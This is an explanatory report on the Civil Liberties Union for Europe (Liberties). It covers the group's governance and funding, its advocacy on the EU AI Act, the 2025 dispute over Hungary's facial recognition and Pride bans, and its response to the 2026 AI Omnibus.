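# The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties): its AI Act advocacy and its reports on rights and the rule of law

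## What is Liberties, who belongs to it and who pays for it?

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, usually shortened to Liberties, is a non-governmental organisation (NGO) with its head office in Berlin and a small presence in Brussels. Its members are national human rights and civil liberties groups from most European Union countries. It lobbies the EU institutions, helps its members with court cases and campaigns, and reports every year on the rule of law in the member states. It has tried to shape laws such as the EU's AI Act of 2024.

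Three institutions make most EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation, runs spending programmes and can take a member state to court for breaking EU law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, each amend the proposal, and both must agree before it becomes law. They usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that the Commission also attends. An NGO can lobby the Commission before a draft appears, and can also lobby members of the Parliament (MEPs) and national ministries. It can see least of the trilogue, where the negotiators decide the final wording.

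The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a short list of uses, such as social scoring and building face databases by scraping images from the internet. High-risk systems fall within a longer list of sensitive areas, including policing, hiring, welfare and migration. Their providers, the companies that develop or sell them, must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Deployers, the bodies that use the systems, also have duties, and some must check how a system may affect people's rights before using it. Below that level, the Act mostly requires openness, such as making sure chatbot users know they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry few duties or none. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules.

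### From a website to a registered organisation

Liberties began as the European Civil Liberties Project at the Open Society Institute, part of the philanthropic network of the financier George Soros. Balázs Dénes had led the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, a Budapest watchdog, for eight years when it announced that he would leave to direct the new project. His successor took over in January 2013. Dénes later told Simon, in *No Legitimacy Without Public Support*, that Open Society had noticed a gap, because the Brussels offices of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch worked mainly on rights outside the EU. His task was to found an organisation that would watch the EU itself. He soon decided that he could not build it from the top down, and started by strengthening national groups.

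Some accounts date Liberties to about 2014 because its forerunner went public that year. The European Foundation of Human Rights (EFHR), a Lithuanian group, described this forerunner in *New human rights network and platform ”Liberties.eu” launched* (2014) as an informal network called the European Liberties Platform, supported by Dénes's project at Open Society. According to APADOR-CH's *Preserve Freedoms and Rights in Europe with Liberties.eu*, twelve NGOs formed the network and opened the liberties.eu website before that year's European elections. Liberties was registered under German law in January 2017, according to its *About us* page, and Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Liberties.eu* also describes it as growing out of the Platform and launching in 2017.

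### Members and governance

The eleven groups that took part in founding Liberties came from Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. Dénes told Simon that Liberties accepted organisations as full members only if they did both legal work and public information campaigns. He said such groups were more common in the former socialist countries, where people from the democratic opposition had founded them around 1990. In much of Western Europe, Liberties had to look harder for them or help new ones start.

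Three more joined in 2024: the Latvian Centre for Human Rights, the Barcelona digital rights collective Xnet, and Malta's Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation, named after an investigative journalist assassinated in 2017. Liberties then counted 22 organisations in 20 member states. When the Danish group Nyt Europa joined in 2025, Liberties put the total at 24 in 21 states. Liberties' *Our Network* lists the same number. Italy, Spain and the Netherlands have two members each, and eighteen other countries have one. Members include the Society for Civil Rights in Germany, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Poland and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Austria, Cyprus, Finland, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal have none, although the Platform of 2014 had included a Greek group.

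Members pay no fee. Their General Assembly appoints the board, and it appointed the latest one on 15 December 2025 for two years. Georgiana Gheorghe, director of the Romanian member APADOR-CH, chairs the board, and the other five board members come from the Belgian, Czech, Danish, Irish and Italian member groups. The outgoing board had one independent member, Julie Broome, who by then worked with the Oak Foundation, a donor to Liberties. The new board's first job was to replace Dénes as director after he stepped down at the end of 2025. Ilina Neshikj, the network coordinator, became interim director on 1 January 2026 and permanent director in March 2026, according to Liberties' *Our Team* page.

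Liberties pays its members, which is unusual for a membership body. In 2024 it paid out €134,883 in small grants and €287,156 for members' part in joint work, together about 26% of its spending. The groups that choose the board therefore also receive the payments. APADOR-CH was among the grant recipients that year.

### How it works

Liberties says it works through advocacy, help with litigation, public mobilisation and communications training. LobbyFacts' *Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties)*, which republishes EU lobbying records, lists eleven advocacy meetings with commissioners, their cabinets or directors-general between October 2017 and November 2023. Four were about SLAPPs (abusive lawsuits that aim to silence critics) and one was about the AI Act. The list does not include meetings with lower-ranking officials, who often write the drafts.

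NGOs can bring cases to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but a rights group normally reaches the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg only if a national court refers a question to that court. Dénes said in 2018 that Liberties could not start its own cases, so it supplies expertise in EU law and helps members file similar cases in several countries at once.

Dénes explained the reasoning behind the training in the same interview. He said rights groups had assumed that pointing out a violation would be enough, and had spoken mostly to politicians and intellectuals. Much of the public saw human rights as something for minorities or for people under distant dictatorships. Facts alone did not help. In France, he said, violent crime was falling, yet people felt unsafe and support for the death penalty was rising. He proposed explaining rights as something that listeners use in their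 own lives.

Israel Butler, a former legal researcher who heads Liberties' work on narrative and framing, produces messaging guides. They are aimed at undecided voters and try to make a positive case from shared values, because a rebuttal would keep attention on the opponent's story. Liberties' *Annual Report 2024* describes guides written with members in Croatia, Hungary, Italy and Sweden on migration, anti-racism and citizenship. One of that year's guides concerns what Liberties calls the "School Child Reform" in Italy, apparently the proposal to open citizenship to children who have gone through Italian schools. The label illustrates the method because it makes listeners think of a pupil in a classroom before they hear words like "migrant" and "naturalisation". The annual report gives the numbers of guides, courses and visits to the training website, but includes no test of whether such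 wording changes minds.

### Allies, drafters and signatories

Liberties usually works on technology with other organisations. Its regular partners include European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups; Access Now, an international digital rights organisation; the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL); and the European Civic Forum. ECNL (2026) lists protecting freedom of association and privacy among its objectives. The European Civic Forum, founded in 2005 according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), presses EU institutions to recognise the role of civil society.

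Liberties' role in joint texts varies. It co-wrote an analysis of the AI Act with ECNL and a third partner that its annual report abbreviates as "ECR", most likely a misprint for the European Civic Forum. It also produced a joint report on disinformation with EDRi and Access Now, which DISARM Framework's *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* records. In 2024 it wrote a briefing against a Commission proposal on disclosing foreign funding of NGOs, and coordinated a joint letter about the proposal that more than 150 organisations signed. On political advertising, it signed a common statement. It also takes part in open letters, such as the 2023 letter on the AI Act.

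A count of signatories can include the Liberties network more than once. *Internasjonale aktører* (2026), a list of international signatories published by Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet, names Liberties and two of its members, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Xnet, as three separate signatories. It also names EDRi and Access Now separately.

Liberties says in its EU Transparency Register entry, which has accounts for 2022, that it is "not a member of any federations or networks", and so not a member of EDRi. According to EDRi's *Our Network*, members vote on its strategy and in its general assembly. Liberties is an ally without those votes. It may have joined since, but the two organisations' separate signatures in 2026 give no sign of this.

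### The accounts

Liberties had an income of €1,610,101 in 2024 and published it donor by donor.

| Source of income, 2024 | Amount (€) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| European Commission, CERV operating grant | 610,368 | 37.9% |
| European Commission, CERV action grant | 265,277 | 16.5% |
| Open Society Foundations | 390,154 | 24.2% |
| Oak Foundation | 150,000 | 9.3% |
| Civitates | 95,000 | 5.9% |
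| Proton Foundation | 45,124 | 2.8% |
| Civicus | 15,722 | 1.0% |
| Transparency International | 15,000 | 0.9% |
| Amnesty International | 9,600 | 0.6% |
| Small donations and other income | 13,856 | 0.9% |

CERV (Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values) is the EU programme that funds civil society groups. Its two grants came to €875,645, or 54% of the total. The larger grant matters more for independence because it is an operating grant, which helps to keep an organisation running, even though Liberties' table labels it "project support". The other is an action grant, which pays for a defined project.

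Liberties passes part of this money on to its members. Even if all of the €422,039 that went to members had come from CERV, the Commission would still have supplied about 38% of what remained.

The dependence is also fairly new. For 2022 the register entry lists €617,000 from Open Society and €610,662 from CERV. By 2024 Open Society's contribution had fallen by more than a third, while the CERV money had grown by 43%. Liberties has since moved Oak and the Ford Foundation to its list of former donors. Its current private donors include Open Society, the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, and the AI Collaborative, an initiative of The Omidyar Group. The link to the Commission continues under a framework partnership from a 2025 call, mentioned in Liberties' *Guidelines for Applicants*. Liberties also awarded another round of grants to members under its 2026 CERV project.

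Private money also matters because networks with such partnerships must find 20% of the funding elsewhere. Losing a private donor can therefore put the EU grant at risk too. In its *Letter on CERV and MFF EU networks*, the European women's network WAVE asks the Commission to relax the 20% condition.

### Refusing government money

Liberties says it takes no funding from "government entities, agencies, or other bodies owned or controlled by them". Its reason is that such funding might come with policy preferences attached, or appear to. On the same web page, Liberties thanks the European Commission for its grants. The two statements are consistent only if "government" means national government. But the stated reason applies to the Commission as well, because the Commission drafts the laws that Liberties lobbies on and decides whether to act against member states that Liberties criticises.

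Dénes distinguished between national and EU funding from early on. In 2018 he said that watchdogs in France, Italy and Spain found it hard to criticise governments whose subsidies they depended on, and in the same conversation he proposed an EU fund for rights groups. The distinction makes sense for a Hungarian NGO that is threatened by its own government and can turn to the EU for help, but it makes less sense when the NGO is commenting on a bill the Commission proposed.

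Critics attacked this arrangement in 2025. Magyar Nemzet, a Hungarian daily close to the Fidesz party, reported in *Csaba Domotor* (2025) that the Fidesz MEP Csaba Dömötör had published a list of Commission contracts with NGOs. Dömötör argued that the next EU budget would take money from farmers and poorer regions and give it to political activists, while real civil organisations live on the support of their communities. The Patriots for Europe Foundation's *NGOs and Lobbying* (2025) has a chapter on EU grants and autonomy. The European Taxpayers Association's *No covert lobbying of the legislative branch by the executive branch* argues on constitutional grounds that the Commission should not pay outside groups to press the Parliament.

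European Civic Forum's *Unprecedented attacks on NGOs in the EU* lists Liberties among the signatories of a joint reply, which CIHRS also published under the same title. The reply accuses some MEPs from the centre-right European People's Party and the far right of fabricating a scandal. Liberties gave its own answer in *Amplify CERV to Protect Rights* (2025). It wrote that neither the Parliament's yearly review of EU spending nor the European Court of Auditors had found wrongdoing by NGOs, yet three political groups still secured a working group on NGO financing. It added that international law protects associations' right to seek funds, and that the Court of Justice relied on this in its 2020 ruling on Hungary's NGO law.

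Liberties has the better case on misuse of money. Even the Taxpayers Association, which wants prosecutions for any proven irregularity, quotes only three recommendations from the auditors, all for improvements in the Commission's administration: clearer rules on what counts as an NGO, better public data on spending, and closer monitoring of respect for EU values.

Whether the funding makes Liberties dependent is a harder question, which a right to receive funds does not settle. While funded largely by CERV, Liberties opposed the Commission's foreign-funding proposal and warned that the Commission's rule-of-law monitoring risked becoming "toothless". This is good evidence that the money did not simply buy its silence. But public criticism cannot rule out subtler effects, such as an organisation choosing a topic because a call for proposals exists. Dénes himself thought that an NGO's best defence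 of its legitimacy was having many small donors, and cited the American Civil Liberties Union's 1.6 million members. His view on this is surprisingly close to Dömötör's. Liberties received €13,856 from small donations and other income in 2024.

### The campaign for a larger CERV

Liberties published its answer as part of a campaign for more of the same funding. CERV has €1.55 billion for 2021 to 2027, about 0.13% of the EU budget, and Liberties wants at least 0.5% in the next budget period. Its main evidence is unmet demand, since the programme funded only 279 of the 2,865 applications it received in 2024. It also asks for multi-year core funding, money for litigation (CERV pays to train lawyers but not to bring cases), and a rapid-response scheme for human rights defenders inside the EU. Other groups made the same demand in Transparency International EU's *Urgent call to strengthen and shield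 European democracy in the upcoming MFF* (the EU's long-term budget).

Liberties is an interested party, and one of the paper's case studies is Liberties' own grant scheme. The scheme gave 17 members between €10,000 and €45,000 each from 2022 to 2025. One recipient, the Dutch group PILP, used its grant for research and legal clinics on the right to protest, and six court cases followed. The campaign also insists that CERV stay a separate fund under the Commission's direct management, so that national governments cannot divert money from their critics.

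The Commission's proposal of 16 July 2025 would double the rights programme's budget, well short of the nearly fourfold share that Liberties wanted. It would also merge the separate fund into AgoraEU, a joint programme with culture and media. Agence Europe's *MFF 2028-2034* reported that some organisations welcomed the doubling and others deplored the merging of programmes. In April 2026, a coalition from all three fields was still pressing the institutions over AgoraEU's final budget in FIDH's *Open Letter* (2026).

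## What did Liberties want from the AI Act, and what did it get?

Liberties wanted the AI Act to apply to police forces, border guards and intelligence services as strictly as to companies. Two earlier campaigns had similar aims. Reclaim Your Face, which EDRi and its allies started in 2020, sought a ban on biometric mass surveillance, the use of faces and other bodily features to track people in public. Its European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign it, fell well short of that number. In November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, more than a hundred organisations jointly called for an Act built around fundamental rights. They wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places and a requirement that anyone using a high-risk system first assess its effect on people's rights.

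EDRi and other digital rights groups led both efforts. It is unclear how much Liberties contributed, although it later pointed its readers to Reclaim Your Face as a resource. Its role in the September 2023 open letter is much better documented.

### Three demands

By then the Parliament and the Council had settled their positions and were negotiating in trilogue. Liberties, ECNL and the European Civic Forum drafted and coordinated *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, an open letter that Amnesty International published. Its 68 signatories included the three drafters and several Liberties members, such as the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU).

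The signatories based their argument more on the rule of law than on privacy. If a public authority uses an AI system in secret, the people affected cannot contest the result in court. They cited Pegasus, the spyware that some EU governments had used against journalists and opposition politicians. Their main remedy was the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), in which the deployer checks how a system would affect people's rights before using it.

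| Demand in the 2023 letter | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FRIAs for all high-risk systems, open to public scrutiny | Article 27 requires them from public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Partly met |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Rejected |
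| No right for providers to exempt themselves | Article 6 lets providers decide, under conditions, that a system in a listed area is not high-risk | Rejected, with some limits |

The AI Omnibus of 2026 has since amended the Act and delayed parts of it.

Liberties and its two partners assessed the Act in *Packed with Loopholes* (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024), a few weeks after the Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024. They concluded that the Act put industry, security services and the police ahead of the rule of law. They made five criticisms: the bans have too many exceptions, companies judge their own risk, fundamental rights impact assessments are weak, national security falls outside the Act, and civil society has no guaranteed part in enforcement.

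### The bans and their exceptions

Article 5 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This technology identifies people by matching them against a database without significant delay. Police may still use it (1) to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, (2) to act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and (3) to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law to use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

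The governments argue that in these few situations the public interest outweighs the danger to rights, and the Act's preamble adopts this argument. For example, comparing footage the next day would do little to help police looking for an abducted child in a railway station.

Day and colleagues replied that the exceptions defeat the purpose of the ban, because they could let the authorities identify and harass protesters. The Act does not permit that use, so their worry makes more sense if it is about the equipment. A police force that installs cameras and software to look for terrorists can also use them at a demonstration, and nobody in the crowd can tell whom the police are looking for. They also feared that governments would cite the Act to legitimise facial recognition that data protection authorities had previously stopped.

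They overstated the gap on one point, writing that police could skip the FRIA in urgent cases. Article 5 lets police postpone registering the system and obtaining approval, but it makes no such exception for the FRIA.

The ban on predictive policing covers only predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, and only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Forecasting crime by neighbourhood remains legal, as does software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Day and colleagues overstated this second exception when they described it as covering any system that supports an officer's assessment. The word "solely" may matter more in practice, since a police force could add another kind of data and argue that the ban no longer applies.

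They also listed gaps in the Act. It bans emotion recognition at work and in schools but not in policing or at borders, despite doubts about whether the technology works at all. Police may still categorise people by biometric features. None of the bans deals specifically with migration, and the EU's own migration databases had until 2030 to comply.

### Who decides what is high-risk

The Commission's proposal treated every system intended for a listed sensitive use as high-risk. Under Article 6 as adopted, a provider can exempt its system from that category if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves finished human work, or checks past decisions for unusual patterns. The provider must document this reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

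There is a reasonable case for such a filter, because without one a program that converts job applications into a standard format would carry the same duties as one that ranks the applicants. But preparatory work can also influence a decision. If a tool summarises welfare files badly, the official may never see the fact that should have decided the case. An exemption also releases deployers from their duties, including the FRIA, so one company's judgment can remove the safeguards in every office that buys its product. Day and colleagues doubted that national authorities would have the money and staff to check these judgments.

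The signatories blamed the "opaque trilogue negotiations" for the loophole, but these were only part of the cause. According to the signatories' 2023 letter, both the Council and the Parliament had already put versions of the loophole into their positions. The signatories were therefore asking both sides to give up something they had chosen, which helps to explain why this demand failed.

### Did Liberties win the rights assessments?

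Day and colleagues wrote that "we", meaning three organisations, "successfully convinced EU institutions of the need for FRIAs" (fundamental rights impact assessments). The claim is partly right. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no FRIA requirement, civil society asked for one, and the final Act includes one.

The order of events makes it hard to give Liberties much separate credit. More than a hundred groups had asked for FRIAs in 2021. The Parliament included them in its position in June 2023, and the letter, which came three months later, asked negotiators to keep the Parliament's text. The letter may have helped MEPs defend FRIAs against the Council, whose position included none. Outsiders cannot easily tell because trilogues are closed, and Day and colleagues did not identify anyone who changed their mind. Liberties can fairly be described as part of a broad coalition that won a weaker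 version of what it wanted.

Under the weaker version in Article 27, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long, who is likely to be affected and what harm might follow. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs. Day and colleagues objected that the deployer does not have to prevent the harm or decide whether it is acceptable. The negotiators had also dropped the duty to consult outsiders, and involving affected groups is now only a suggestion in the preamble. Police and migration authorities do not even have to publish a summary, because their entries go into a non-public part of the EU database.

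Their list leaves out what may be the largest gap, which is that most private companies do not have to carry out a FRIA. An ordinary employer that uses AI to sort job applicants is deploying a high-risk system, but Article 27 does not require the employer to assess it. The letter had asked for assessments of all high-risk systems.

### National security and the Council of Europe's treaty

Governments defended the security exemption by citing the EU treaties, which leave national security solely to each member state. They also pointed to the operational needs of intelligence work. The exemption covers private companies as well as state agencies, but only for AI systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. If police later use such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies.

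Day and colleagues called the result a "rights-free zone". They accepted that security could justify exceptions, but wanted authorities to assess them case by case. They argued that the blanket exemption conflicts with the case law of the Court of Justice, and that a government could use it to introduce mass biometric surveillance that the Act otherwise forbids. The Court has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but it did so in disputes over data that telecoms companies had to keep or hand over, where an EU directive already covered the companies. The AI Act's drafters tried to prevent the same argument from applying by explicitly exempting companies. The "rights-free" label also overstates the effect, since national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind intelligence services. The exemption removes the Act's own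 checks, which matters most in countries where courts and parliaments supervise those services poorly.

Day and colleagues also wrote that the final AI Act "tipped the scales" towards a similarly broad security exemption in the first international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, was then finishing that treaty. The timing fits, because the EU settled the Act's main terms in December 2023 and the treaty's negotiators finished in March 2024. But Day and colleagues did not explain how the Act influenced the treaty, and countries outside the EU, including the United States and the United Kingdom, also took part in the talks and had their own security interests. The Act may have made the exemption easier to agree without being decisive.

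The two exemptions also differ in wording. The treaty does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect national security, but it adds that those activities must respect international law, including human rights. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

### A small part in enforcement

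The fifth criticism is that groups like Liberties have limited powers once the Act applies. Day and colleagues noted that an organisation can represent a group of victims only where consumer rights are at stake. It could act for people harmed by a credit-scoring system, but not for protesters scanned by police in the street. Authorities must take complaints into account but don't have to answer them. Civil society's only formal seat is on an advisory forum that also includes business.

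This is slightly too pessimistic, because the Act allows any person or organisation to complain to a national authority. HCLU could complain in its own name about police surveillance, though it could not force the authority to act. National authorities are also the main enforcers of the bans, and they may be reluctant to confront their own government. A dispute of this kind arose in Hungary a year after the paper appeared.

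### Hungary's facial recognition law

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament, where Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party then had a two-thirds majority, amended three laws within 24 hours and without consultation. The changes required police to ban any assembly that displays or promotes homosexuality or gender change, which in practice meant Pride marches. Attending a banned assembly became an infraction, a minor offence that carries a fine. Police could previously use facial recognition only for infractions punishable by detention. From 15 April they could use it for any infraction, including jaywalking.

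*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska and colleagues, 2025), written by lawyers from Liberties, ECNL, EDRi and HCLU, describes how the facial recognition system works. Police send a still image to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The system converts the face into a biometric template, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with templates made from official photographs, such as those on identity cards, passports and driving licences. It returns codes for the five closest matches, of which at least four must normally be people other than the one in the image. An officer then decides which of the five may be the suspect.

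The authors argued that this breaks the Article 5 ban. Their argument has three steps:

- **It happens in real time.** The Act's definition includes short delays. The Commission's guidelines treat a use as real-time unless so much time has passed that the person has probably left the scene. A march lasts for hours, so matching a photograph taken twenty minutes earlier could count.
- **It serves law enforcement.** The ban covers the investigation of criminal offences, and Hungary might reply that an infraction is not a crime. The authors answered that Hungary's own data protection law puts infractions under the EU's police data rules, and that the Court of Justice looks at an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label. Otherwise a government could escape the ban by renaming offences.
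- **No exception applies.** People walking in a Pride march are not missing, planning an attack or suspected of a serious crime. Hungary's stated aim of protecting children is not on the list.

The second and third steps look strong. The first depends on facts the authors did not have. They assumed from their reading of the law that police could connect directly to the institute's database during a march, and that the images would come from police video. They filed a freedom of information request to confirm this, and asked the Commission's AI Office to question the Hungarian authorities. *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, Liberties' version for general readers, is much less cautious and says the system "clearly fits" the definition.

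A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that legality would depend on the same point, whether police used live or retrospective matching, as Biometric Update reported in *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance*. The Act treats retrospective matching as high-risk rather than banning it, and the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped to write the Act, thought that the Hungarian law appeared to allow live surveillance and so fell under the ban. Seventeen EU governments also asked the Commission to use its full powers if Hungary did not change course, though they objected to the anti-Pride measures as a whole.

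The Commission correctly describes how the Act classifies a particular use, but this does not resolve the complaint, because a member state can break EU law by passing a law that conflicts with it. If the Hungarian law authorises live matching without the Act's safeguards, the Commission could challenge the law itself without proof that police had ever carried out such matching.

### Two marches and an appeal to Brussels

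Before Budapest Pride, nearly 50 groups urged the Commission to act. The march took place on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, and police did not intervene. The city council had helped protect it by declaring it a municipal event. Attendance estimates range from about 250,000 to the organisers' figure of 350,000 or more.

Police then banned the Pride march in Pécs, a city in southern Hungary, and Hungary's supreme court upheld the ban. In *Civil Society Calls on Commission to Act* (2025), a letter of 29 September, Liberties, ECNL, EDRi and HCLU asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure and to seek interim measures from the Court of Justice to stop Hungary applying the laws while the case was pending. They called the Pécs march the first event to fall fully under the new laws, because Budapest Pride had been a municipal event. The Hungarian authorities did not accept that distinction,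 and prosecutors later charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, over the march there.

Pécs Pride went ahead on 4 October despite the ban. It is unclear whether police used facial recognition on anyone at either march. The September letter accused Hungary of "preparing to deploy" it, which is not evidence that it did so. The Commission had not opened the procedure that the groups wanted, either. In EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), published twelve days after the march, Iwańska was still complaining of the EU's "silence".

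### The ruling and the change of government

An older case, C-769/22, eventually undercut the Pride ban. In it, the Commission had sued Hungary over its 2021 "child protection" law, which restricted minors' access to portrayals of homosexuality and transgender identity. On 21 April 2026, nine days after Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán and won a two-thirds majority, the Court of Justice ruled that the law breached EU rules on services and data protection and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. As Wahl (2026) explains in *Hungary*, the Court also found for the first time that a member state had violated Article 2 of the EU Treaty, which lists the Union's founding values. It limited such findings to "manifest and particularly serious" breaches.

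The ban on Pride assemblies referred back to the child protection law, so the ruling removed the ban's legal basis, although the judges did not rule on facial recognition or the AI Act. On 4 June 2026 prosecutors dropped the charges against Karácsony and the organiser of Pécs Pride, citing the judgment.

Police allowed Budapest Pride that month although the ban was still law. Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at HCLU, told Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, that police could have justified this by citing the precedence of EU law, but had not. That left the suspicion that they had followed political wishes in both years, and that a later government could revive the ban. RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026) reported that Magyar had said earlier in June that his government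 was ready to amend the rules if civil society groups thought it necessary. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that civil society groups asked for such an amendment nine days later.

On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament repealed the anti-LGBTQ passages of the child protection law by 139 votes to 51 (Bayer, 2026, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*). A campaigner from the Háttér Association, a Hungarian LGBTQ group, welcomed the repeal but said that further reforms were needed (Robson, 2026, *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*).

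The repeal removes the content rule on which the Pride ban relied. The power to use facial recognition for any infraction, including jaywalking and joining a banned march, is in a separate act. In *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*, Kárpáti relayed a warning from the news site EUobserver that the rules allowing biometric surveillance had stayed in force under the new government. It is unclear whether parliament has since changed them.

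## How has Liberties responded to later changes in EU digital law?

While Liberties was asking the Commission to enforce the AI Act in Hungary, the Commission was preparing to amend the Act. It called the plan simplification and invited comments in autumn 2025. Although Liberties had criticised the Act's loopholes a year earlier, its response, *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), opposed weakening the Act and asked the Commission to apply it on schedule.

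Liberties opposed two proposals that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. The AI Omnibus amends the AI Act. The Data Omnibus would amend the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the ePrivacy Directive, which protects private communications and the information stored on people's devices.

### Eight months from proposal to law

Lawmakers moved quickly on the AI Omnibus because they wanted to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), the Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, which the Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law entered into force on 27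 July.

*The AI Omnibus* (Naranjo, 2026), published by Liberties, describes the 423 votes in favour of the law in June as a large majority. The number is correct, but HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) also records 57 votes against and 174 abstentions, so about 65% of the MEPs who voted, counting abstentions, supported the law.

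Naranjo linked the result to a change in Parliament's majorities since it passed the AI Act. The roll call gives this limited support. The European People's Party, the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens cast 373 of the 423 votes in favour, and the same four groups had passed the AI Act in 2024. Even among the Greens, 35 of the 46 who voted were in favour. Three groups to the right of the People's Party accounted for 135 of the abstentions, and only the Left voted mostly against. But a final vote cannot show who shaped the text, and the People's Party may have bargained harder because it could also seek votes on its right.

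### The case for delay, and Liberties' reply

The Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply yet. The Act states many high-risk duties in general terms, such as making a system accurate and robust, and technical standards turn these into testable requirements. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. The Parliament and the Council accepted this reasoning in the preamble to the adopted law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and added that the changes would not reduce protection. In a statement carried in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council said that greater legal certainty would help innovation and growth.

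Liberties had answered the point about standards before the Commission made its proposal. It wrote that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards, because company representatives had so much influence over the drafting. Even if that is right, a small software firm that had no part in the drafting would still have had to comply without standards. Liberties wanted the Commission to issue guidance while the Act took effect, and warned that a delay would penalise companies that had already prepared.

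In its *Response to the Call for Evidence for the Digital Fitness Check* (2026), a submission to a wider Commission review of digital law, Liberties argued that the real problem was weak enforcement. It cited a figure from noyb, an Austrian data protection group, that only about 1.3% of cases before national data protection authorities end in a fine. The submission also listed problems with enforcing the AI Act, including underfunded and understaffed authorities. The Commission had given a similar reason for postponing the deadline, but Liberties argued that postponing it would also delay fixing these problems.

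Liberties' criticism of the missing impact assessment, the study in which the Commission normally compares the likely effects of a proposal, was better supported. Simon wrote in *The Digital Omnibus* that the Commission had skipped this step by claiming that fundamental rights would not be affected. Turki (2026) independently reported in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission made the proposal without a comprehensive assessment. The preamble's assurance that protection will not fall therefore rests on little published analysis. A fair comparison would weigh companies' savings against the effects on job applicants and welfare claimants, who must wait longer for the Act's safeguards.

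### What Liberties asked for and what changed

| Liberties' demand | Adopted AI Omnibus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No delay to the high-risk duties | Start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed areas such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Rejected |
| Keep the public register of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category | Providers must still register, but with less information | Largely met |
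| Keep FRIAs separate from data protection assessments | The FRIA remains a separate duty, but deployers may reuse parts of the other assessment | Partly met |
| Apply the transparency rules for AI-generated content on time | AI generators already on the market got four extra months to mark their output | Partly met |
| Assess the impact before changing the law | The Commission made no comprehensive assessment | Rejected |

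The delay will have effects long after December 2027. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Delaying the duties also delays the cut-off for this exemption. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Liberties warned that people would be exposed to errors and discrimination "for far longer", but it did not mention this exemption in its summaries of the law, although doing so would have strengthened its argument.

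The postponed duties include the FRIA that Liberties and its allies had worked for. No deployer has to carry one out before December 2027.

#### The register

The Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register AI systems in the EU's public database if they had declared those systems exempt themselves. Simon compared this to letting food companies stop listing their ingredients. The deal reached in May kept the registration requirement, which Naranjo and Day (2026) called the only good news in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*.

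However, the register has become less useful because providers no longer have to briefly summarize why they consider a system not high-risk, or list the countries where they offer it. A journalist can still find out that a company has exempted its hiring tool and which legal condition it relied on. The company's reasoning stays in its files, available to national authorities on request but not to the public.

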